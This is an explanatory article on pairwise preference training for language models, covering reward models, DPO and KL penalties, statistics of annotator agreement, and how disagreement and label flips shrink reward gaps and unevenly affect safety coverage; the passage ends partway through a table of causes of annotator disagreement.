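# How annotator agreement shapes safety coverage in pairwise preference training

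## How models are trained on choices between two answers

Pairwise preference training adjusts a language model using choices between two answers to the same prompt. An annotator, often a paid worker, reads both answers and picks one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that annotators picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF and related methods to shape a model's tone and helpfulness and to teach it which requests to decline.

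Preference tuning is one stage of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Safety training relies heavily on somebody's judgement because a program cannot check whether an answer about self-harm was good the way it can check a sum.

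The annotator choosing between the two answers is now often another language model. Lambert puts the cost of one comparison at a dollar or more for a human and less than a cent for a model, and describes human labels as noisier but less biased than model labels. A model judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair removes disagreement from the data without settling which annotators were right.

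### From a prompt to a label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer an annotator chose. In one example from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, someone asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline as a way to train an animal, while the other starts to list acceptable methods. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of annotators disagreeing over a refusal on safety grounds. A contested pair is one on which annotators disagree, whatever their reasons.

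The meaning of a preference label depends on the question the annotator was asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected labels for an early assistant. Crowdworkers were asked to provoke a model into harmful replies and then choose the more harmful of two, so training for harmlessness favored the answer they did not pick. They mostly used their own intuitions about what counts as harm. The team vetted them by the quality of their writing, not by how often they agreed, and later found that its own researchers and the crowdworkers gave the same label only about 63% of the time.

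The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so a mild preference counted as much in training as a strong one.

Another design collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had 28 annotators, working jointly with AI, judge the two separately and sort answers into 19 harm categories, such as privacy violation, drugs and animal abuse. On the pet prompt, an annotator may find the list of methods both more helpful and more harmful than the refusal. A single label forces the annotator to trade one off against the other and doesn't record how they did it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a version of their model Alpaca2 tuned on separate labels beat the untuned model on harmlessness in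 94.0% of comparisons, while a version tuned on single labels did so in 88.6%. The training algorithm also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### The reward model

Human annotators cannot score every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that gives one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

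P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. In the pet example, if the refusal and the list of methods have the same score, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses the refusal is 50%. If the refusal scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward gap, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

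Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the reward gap is zero, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Each pair pushes on the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gives to the recorded choice, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect. Opposite labels on the same pair push the scores in opposite directions, which is how annotator disagreement can affect the reward gap.

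*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the field, describes assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. The model assumes that preferences depend only on differences in reward and that they are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. People violate both assumptions. The model also gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent annotators who want different things. Suppose the reward model gives the pet refusal a 60% chance of being chosen. Every annotator might be unsure, or 60% might firmly reject hitting animals while 40% firmly see nothing wrong with it. The difference in reward is the same in both cases. The survey cites a result that two-way comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

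Within these limits, the scores can predict annotators' choices quite accurately. Bai and colleagues compared the reward gaps between answers with actual choices on held-out data. They found a good match for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. However, such a model predicts the choices of annotators from the same pool, so its scores reflect whether an answer would hurt anyone only to the extent that those choices do.

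### From reward to behaviour

The reward model then serves as a stand-in for the annotators. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards odd text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

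maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger β penalizes this movement more, which keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model even when moving further would earn more reward. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, which are the only ones it scores reliably, and helps prevent the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

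This objective has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) for the tuned model's. At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the expression for one answer by that for the other gives:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the pet refusal and the list of methods, and the refusal's reward is 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance that an annotator picks it. With β = 1, the tuned model favours the refusal by about 1.5 to 1, the same odds as the annotators. With β = 0.1, it favours the refusal by about 55 to 1. A modest preference among annotators can become near-uniform behaviour in the model, although real training only approximates this optimum.

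Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that the reward appears as a function of the two models' probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model:

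DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. This weighting reflects the model's error on the recorded label and doesn't account for how sure the annotators were. Lambert lists treating every pair equally as one of DPO's weaknesses.

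He also notes that DPO widens the gap between the two answers, but in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling more. This bears on safety because a model trained on the pet pair could become less likely to write that particular refusal and more likely to write answers that nobody compared. How much this matters in practice is not well known. Several controlled comparisons found that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers use it widely because it is much simpler.

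### Where the disagreement goes

Both losses need only one label per pair, and most pairs in common datasets have only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four MultiPref annotations for each comparison in its training set "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several labels per pair, so it had to discard most comparisons from one of its source datasets because only one person had judged them.

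When a pair has several labels, the standard practice is to take a majority vote, according to Zhang and colleagues. This produces a pooled preference, which combines several people's labels into one without recording who gave which. If three of four annotators chose the pet refusal, the pair would enter training just as it would after a unanimous vote. If one of the four labels were drawn at random instead, the pair would have a three-in-four chance of entering as a vote for the refusal and a one-in-four chance of entering as a vote for the list. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) therefore treats pooling legitimate differences as a decision about which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

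Pooling annotators' labels hides a lot of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Earlier public releases of both datasets gave only the combined labels, and the original HelpSteer2 release also left out the examples with high disagreement.

### Safety coverage

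Safety coverage is how evenly a trained model behaves safely across harm categories, dialects and groups of people. A model can be safe on average and still fail particular people. Raheja and Pochhi use "coverage" in a different, statistical sense from preference learning, meaning how well the training data span the answers a model might give.

Two studies suggest that safety coverage is uneven. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared models with and without safety training across languages and found several languages whose speakers got both weaker protection and a larger loss of usefulness than English speakers. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) sorted attacks by the people a harmful answer would be about or against. In both English and Portuguese, models defended better than average against attacks on Black and LGBTQIA+ people and worse than average against attacks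 on disabled people. The spread between groups was narrower in Portuguese, partly because some of the groups with the largest bias appeared in only one of the two languages.

Differences like these could come from a model's pretraining text, the choice of safety prompts, or weaker skill in a language. They could also come from the labels. The trained model might protect people less where annotators agree less, whether about some kinds of harm or about harm to some groups. This would happen only if low agreement weakens what the reward model learns and that weakness carries over into the tuned model's behaviour.

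### Agreement, separation and correctness

A "clear" preference pair can mean three easily confused things: that annotators agree on it, that the model's internal representation separates the preferred answer from the rejected one, or that the label is correct.

Annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. It differs from preference distinguishability, which is how far apart preferred and rejected examples lie in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model converts a text. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, measured distinguishability on statements that either fit or do not fit a given persona. In the language model Llama-2-7B, fitting and unfitting statements lay further apart for "agreeableness" than for "subscribes to total utilitarianism". The persona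 determined the correct response to each statement, so the difference arose without any disagreement among annotators. Annotators may also disagree about which of two answers is better when the model represents them very differently, as it probably does with a flat refusal and a list of methods.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data typically has no "true label", because people may legitimately want different answers. A label can still be recorded wrongly, and the flip rate is the probability that it points the opposite way from the preference it is meant to record. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator's label as a coin flip, which matches the annotator's preference half the time, so someone who is careless on a fifth of the pairs has a flip rate of one tenth. Two careful annotators from an evenly divided population will disagree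 half the time, even though their flip rate is zero.

Even one person's labels may not record a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs in one dataset, PRISM, and about a third in the other, PluriHarms. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were not identical.

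A faithfully recorded preference can also be a poor guide to safety. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between medical answers and also rated them on safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes. It was rated lower much less often, at 2.1% for accuracy and 4.0% for harmlessness. The clinicians therefore often chose on grounds other than safety, and a reward model fitted to their votes would learn those grounds.

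## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance: two people who label answers "harmful" or "safe" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them. Most other statistics therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, but they define chance differently and suit different kinds of label.

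### The main statistics

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, applies when the same two annotators sort every item into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If developers shuffle which answer in a preference pair appears first, each position should be chosen about half the time, which puts chance agreement close to 50%. Kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. The 63% match between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.26.

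Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each item, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three of four annotators choose the refusal in the pet example, three of the six pairs agree, so the item scores 0.5. A two-two split scores 0.33. The statistic averages these scores and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each label. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that every item needs the same number of labels, but the labels can come from different people.

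Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can be computed even when some labels are missing, and it can give some disagreements more weight than others. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, alpha with squared distances gives a disagreement between 0 and 4 sixteen times the weight of one between 3 and 4, while Fleiss' kappa weights them equally.

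For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between annotators or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common versions, which differ partly in whether they describe one person's rating or the average of several.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Main weakness |
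|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any categories, two annotators at a time | Includes lucky matches |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, same two annotators throughout | Falls when one label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, equal number of labels per item | Falls when one label is rare; ignores near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores, with gaps allowed | Depends on the chosen measure of distance |
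| ICC | Numerical scores | Depends on the version and on how varied the items are |

Agreement figures depend heavily on whether they describe one annotator or a panel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for single grades on a scale from 0 to 4, and an ICC of 0.802 for panel averages. Most preference datasets keep one label per pair, so the single-annotator figure better reflects the reliability of their training signal.

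There is no settled threshold for acceptable agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual minimum for kappa. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring safety and fairness, and 0.80 when the scores decide whether a system can be released. Preference labels can fall far short of these thresholds. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people relabeled existing preference pairs with an alpha of 0.25, and the new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time.

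Low agreement can result from an ambiguous question or differences in what people want, as well as from careless work. High agreement can also mislead. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators may agree because they share a flawed assumption. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so hard that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

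### Why rare harms get low kappas

Suppose two annotators label answers from two harm categories. Each annotator marks half of the answers as harmful in the first category and 6% in the second.

| | Balanced labels | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45% | 1% |
| Both say safe | 45% | 89% |
| They disagree | 10% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
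| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

When harm is rare, two annotators who mostly answer "safe" will usually agree regardless of what the items contain. If each labels 6% of items unsafe, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are also about 0.11 here. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, and kappa was zero.

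The low kappa is informative, although statisticians often call this result a paradox. Out of every 100 answers in the rare-harm category, one annotator marks six as harmful, and the other agrees about one of those six. With balanced labels, one annotator marks 50 as harmful, and the other agrees about 45 of them. Anyone relying on these two people to spot harmful answers has much more reason to worry about the rare harm.

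The trouble is that kappa also falls when the annotators are equally skilled. Suppose each annotator independently gives the correct label 95% of the time, for harmful and safe answers alike. Their raw agreement is 90.5% in every sample, but kappa depends on how many of the answers are harmful:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
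| 2% | 0.25 |

A study could report a kappa of 0.81 for insults and 0.25 for weapons advice even if its annotators recognised both equally well. Adding more harmful weapons answers to the sample would raise the lower figure without any change in the annotators. A ranking of harm categories by kappa therefore partly reflects how common harmful answers were in each sample. The ICC has a similar weakness. It falls when all the answers in a category are about equally severe, because there is little real variation to detect.

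Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates. It gives 0.80 for the balanced labels above and 0.89 for the rare harm, the reverse of their order under kappa. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and their answers had a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. That threshold looks cautious, because the annotators in the last table would still have a kappa of 0.80 at 60%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or using the same verbal scale to describe both.

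AC1 doesn't solve the problem for safety work. Its high value for the rare harm comes mostly from answers that both annotators consider safe, and it barely reflects their disagreement about ten of the eleven answers that either of them flagged. A fair comparison between categories needs the full table of labels, or at least the base rates and the agreement on flagged items.

Kraus and Kroll ran two safety filters on 7,795 questions. The filters gave the same verdict on 87% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.094. Kappa was low partly because flagged questions were rare, and partly because one filter flagged 1,052 questions while the other flagged 87.

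The base-rate problem largely doesn't affect preference pairs if the order of the answers is random. Agreement depends instead on how different the two answers are. Annotators will probably agree more when comparing a refusal with full instructions than when comparing two cautious answers, even if they feel the same way about the harm.

### Agreement within and between groups

A single agreement figure for all annotators can hide a split between groups. Suppose two equally large groups label an answer, and everyone in one group calls it harmful while everyone in the other calls it safe. Each annotator agrees with everyone in their own group and no one in the other, so in a large pool overall agreement is about 50%. Overall agreement would also be about 50% if everyone had chosen a label by tossing a coin, but then it would be about the same within groups as between them. Separate figures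 for agreement within and between groups are therefore needed to distinguish a firm split from general uncertainty.

These comparisons require many labels per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most projects collect only three to five labels per conversation, which would leave many groups with one annotator or none. They had every annotator judge the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and kept the labels from 104 people.

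The choice of statistic can change which group appears to agree most. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine annotators when they measured inter-rater reliability, but among White annotators when they measured the share who chose their group's most popular label. Base rates may explain some of this difference, because a group that labels nearly everything safe will have large majorities even if its members agree little more than chance would predict.

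A multilevel model tries to separate these influences by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = average + item + group + annotator + (group × item) + error

The item term reflects how harmful people in general find an answer. The group and annotator terms capture general strictness, so a lenient person's ratings are lower overall. The group × item term is the most relevant to safety coverage, because it is large when a group sees harm in particular answers that other people consider fine. Fitting the model estimates how much variation comes from each term. For yes-or-no labels, the sum of the terms passes through a sigmoid, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model also pulls the estimates for very small groups towards the average, so a few unusual annotators are less likely to be mistaken for a group difference.

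The model can distinguish an annotator's personal view about an item from a slip only if the same annotator labels that item more than once.

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people chose between pairs of AI answers, some of which drew on personal information about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 choices without seeing their earlier ones. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives some support to Anthropic's decision to drop the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

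A retest can give a rough estimate of the flip rate. If a person has a stable preference and each label independently points the wrong way with probability f, then:

repeat agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

Repeat agreement of 68% implies a flip rate of about 20%. Two different people with identical preferences and the same flip rate would also agree only 68% of the time. This is within the 59% to 72% range of agreement between different people in the preference studies above, so individuals' own inconsistency could explain much of the apparent disagreement between them. The 20% estimate is probably too high, because participants could also answer "about the same", and any such answer would count as a failure to repeat the choice.

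People can be much more consistent with themselves on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings stayed highly consistent, but the correlation between different annotators was only 0.445 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that they had steady but different ideas of what counts as similar.

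### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They studied PRISM, in which people scored AI answers from conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted one person's scores for two similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts within an annotator's ratings. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

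These percentages are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical answers, so people may have had good reason to score many of the others differently. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, calculated from a far larger pool of pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

The PluriHarms ratings all come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the appendix's definitions, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as expected. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because both prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding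 a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, depending on what catches their attention. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person.
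- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the question.
- A genuine preference reflects a real view, though the view may not be fully settled.

They applied this scheme to the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample is small and contains only inconsistent responses, so it cannot show how common each type is overall. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes.

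The most important claim for safety is that less consistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. Unlike the 15-point test, this analysis divides the variance of each annotator's ratings for a kind of harm by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Annotators below the median on this ratio, the more consistent half, rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

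If careless or unformed judgements tend to be lenient, averaging more of them would not remove the bias. But the ratio may not measure carelessness well. One kind of harm can include both mild and severe requests, and an annotator who tells them apart will get a higher ratio than one who rates them all as severe. The flips came from simulated panels of five, and a flipped verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only the less consistent ones, with no explanation of how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

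Ghafouri and colleagues also fitted a multilevel model to the inconsistency ratio in PluriHarms. Annotators' race, gender, age, education and politics predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. About half of the remaining variation was between kinds of harm, and about a tenth was between annotators. Label instability therefore seems to depend more on the kind of harm than on the annotator, although some kinds of harm may have included a wider range of prompts.

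Ghafouri and colleagues consider the view that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator their own noise level. They reply that a noise term doesn't distinguish responses with no preference behind them, which developers should discard, from responses driven by the question's wording, where developers should improve the question. They also doubt that errors average out over many labels, because the errors they found appear to be systematic. They consider inattention as another explanation, but say that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to an annotation budget.

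The researchers concede that human preference labels may become less important as developers turn to checkable tasks and synthetic data, and that nobody knows how widespread these problems are in other datasets. They did not test the effect on reward models, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

### Are choices more reliable than ratings?

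Pairwise choices avoid one source of disagreement, which is that people use rating scales differently. One person may score an answer 60 and another may score it 80, even when they rank every answer in the same order.

The best controlled comparison of choices and ratings is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert rated the paintings in one category and also chose between pairs of them. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly people rank the same items, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more choices than ratings, but agreement was still higher for choices when the researchers equalised the numbers. Choices also produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic criterion, such as composition.

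*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found a similar advantage with eight participants. It converted each person's ratings into the choices they implied, so that agreement could be measured the same way for both methods, and people still agreed more when they compared captions directly. However, choices can lose information. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators produced more ties when they only picked the better of two translations than when they marked the errors.

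The evidence is thinner for AI answers. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for grades and a kappa of 0.421 for choices. The higher figure for grades doesn't settle which format is more reliable, because alpha can give partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, while kappa gives none. Choices are probably somewhat more reliable when annotators disagree mainly because they use the scale differently. They will help much less when annotators disagree about the harm itself. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with hitting a dog and someone who finds it cruel will disagree in either format.

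## How agreement sets the size of the reward gap

Suppose a very large crowd labels the pet pair and a share p of them choose the refusal. The reward model must settle on a single gap, g, between the refusal's score and the score of the list of methods. Averaged over the crowd, the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is:

loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

Votes for the refusal pull the gap up and votes for the list pull it down. The slope of the loss is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives:

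g = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the refusal. It is zero when annotators split evenly and infinite when they all pick the refusal. The result also applies to DPO, which uses the same loss with a different expression for the reward.

Agreement also affects how training starts. An untrained reward model has a gap near zero, where σ(g) is 1/2, so the first push on the gap is proportional to p − 1/2. (How fast the gap then grows depends partly on how differently the model represents the two answers.)

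Agreement also affects how many labels developers need. If each label favors the safer answer with probability p, that answer leads by n(2p − 1) votes on average among n labels, while the random variation in its lead grows with √n. To keep the lead equally clear relative to that variation, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)².

| Share choosing the safer answer (p) | Best-fitting gap | First push (p − 1/2) | Relative number of labels needed | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority picks the safer answer |
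|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100 | about 270 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 3 |

At p = 0.55, a pair's only label favours the less safe answer 45% of the time.

The gap also grows faster as agreement approaches 100%. Moving from 50% to 59% agreement adds 0.36 to the gap, while moving from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. A few dissenters therefore change the gap far more on a nearly unanimous pair than on a divided one.

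### Random flips

Now let each recorded label point the wrong way with probability f, the flip rate. A vote for the refusal can be a real one recorded correctly or a vote for the list recorded wrongly, so the recorded share is:

p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

Flips pull every vote share towards one half. With f = 0.2, roughly the upper estimate from the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a true share of 0.90 becomes 0.74 and the gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.05. A true share of 0.55 becomes 0.53, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Even if every annotator preferred the refusal, the gap would be only 1.39.

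Flips also make labels less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper bound on the error of a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the bound the same as it would be without flips takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The proof assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that the developer knows it.

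The assumption of equal flip rates is doubtful for safety data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the instability of harm ratings depended more on the kind of harm than on the annotator. If 90% of people truly prefer the safer answer for each of two harms, but the flip rate is 5% for one and 30% for the other, their reward gaps will be 1.82 and 0.66. The reward model would protect people less against the second harm, even though the same share of people prefer the safer answer for both.

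Symmetric flips can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it while f is below one half, whereas mistakes that mostly go in one direction can reverse it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the refusal, but a fifth of those people carelessly choose the list and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The recorded share for the refusal is then 48%, and the gap has the wrong sign. If the lenient ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found among their less consistent annotators reflect carelessness, they would be a problem of this kind.

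### What the gap does to the tuned model

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the safer answer by exp(g/β). Substituting the best-fitting gap gives:

tuned odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Take a starting model that writes the safer answer 20% of the time and the other answer 80% of the time, so that the starting odds are 0.25. The tuned model would write the safer answer this often:

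| Share of annotators choosing it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, weak agreement barely changes the model. At β = 0.1, even a 55% majority produces mostly safe answers, and at β = 0.01 the share of safe answers would be above 99.9% in all three rows. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if two answers start out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 turns an 80% majority for one answer into a 99.9999% probability that the model gives it.

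A small β can compensate for low agreement, but there are two problems. The first is that it amplifies errors just as much as real preferences. If a shortage of labels makes a 55% majority look like a 45% minority, the share of safe answers at β = 0.1 drops to 3% instead of rising to 65%. At β = 1, the same error gives 17% instead of 23%. When β is small, the sign of the gap matters much more than its size, and contested pairs are the most likely to get the wrong sign.

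The other problem is that safe answers may start out very rare. If the starting model writes the safer answer once in a thousand times, then at β = 0.1 a 90% majority still raises its probability to nearly 100%, and a 75% majority raises it to 98%, but a 55% majority raises it to only 0.7%. Such imbalances appear to be common. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) generated random pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and found that the starting model usually assigned nearly all of the probability to one of the two. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer generally becomes less probable with each added word.

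Xiao and colleagues also point out that the tuned model reproduces the annotators' vote share only when β = 1 and both answers start equally likely. With no penalty, the model would give the majority's answer every time, even if the split were 51% to 49%. Stopping training early reduces these effects but doesn't remove them, because the optimum itself is skewed.

### Testing the formula on contested pairs

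If real reward models followed the formula, they would give small gaps to contested pairs and large gaps to agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each pair and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between scores as a preference. They counted 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as diverging. These counts exclude pairs for which everyone reported ties or only slight preferences. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that small disagreements count less than large ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

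Such choices affect how common disagreement looks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) groups MultiPref's four annotators into a pair of crowdworkers and a pair of screened experts. It reports agreement within both pairs on only 27.6% of the items.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by the likely cause of the disagreement. One pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
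|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

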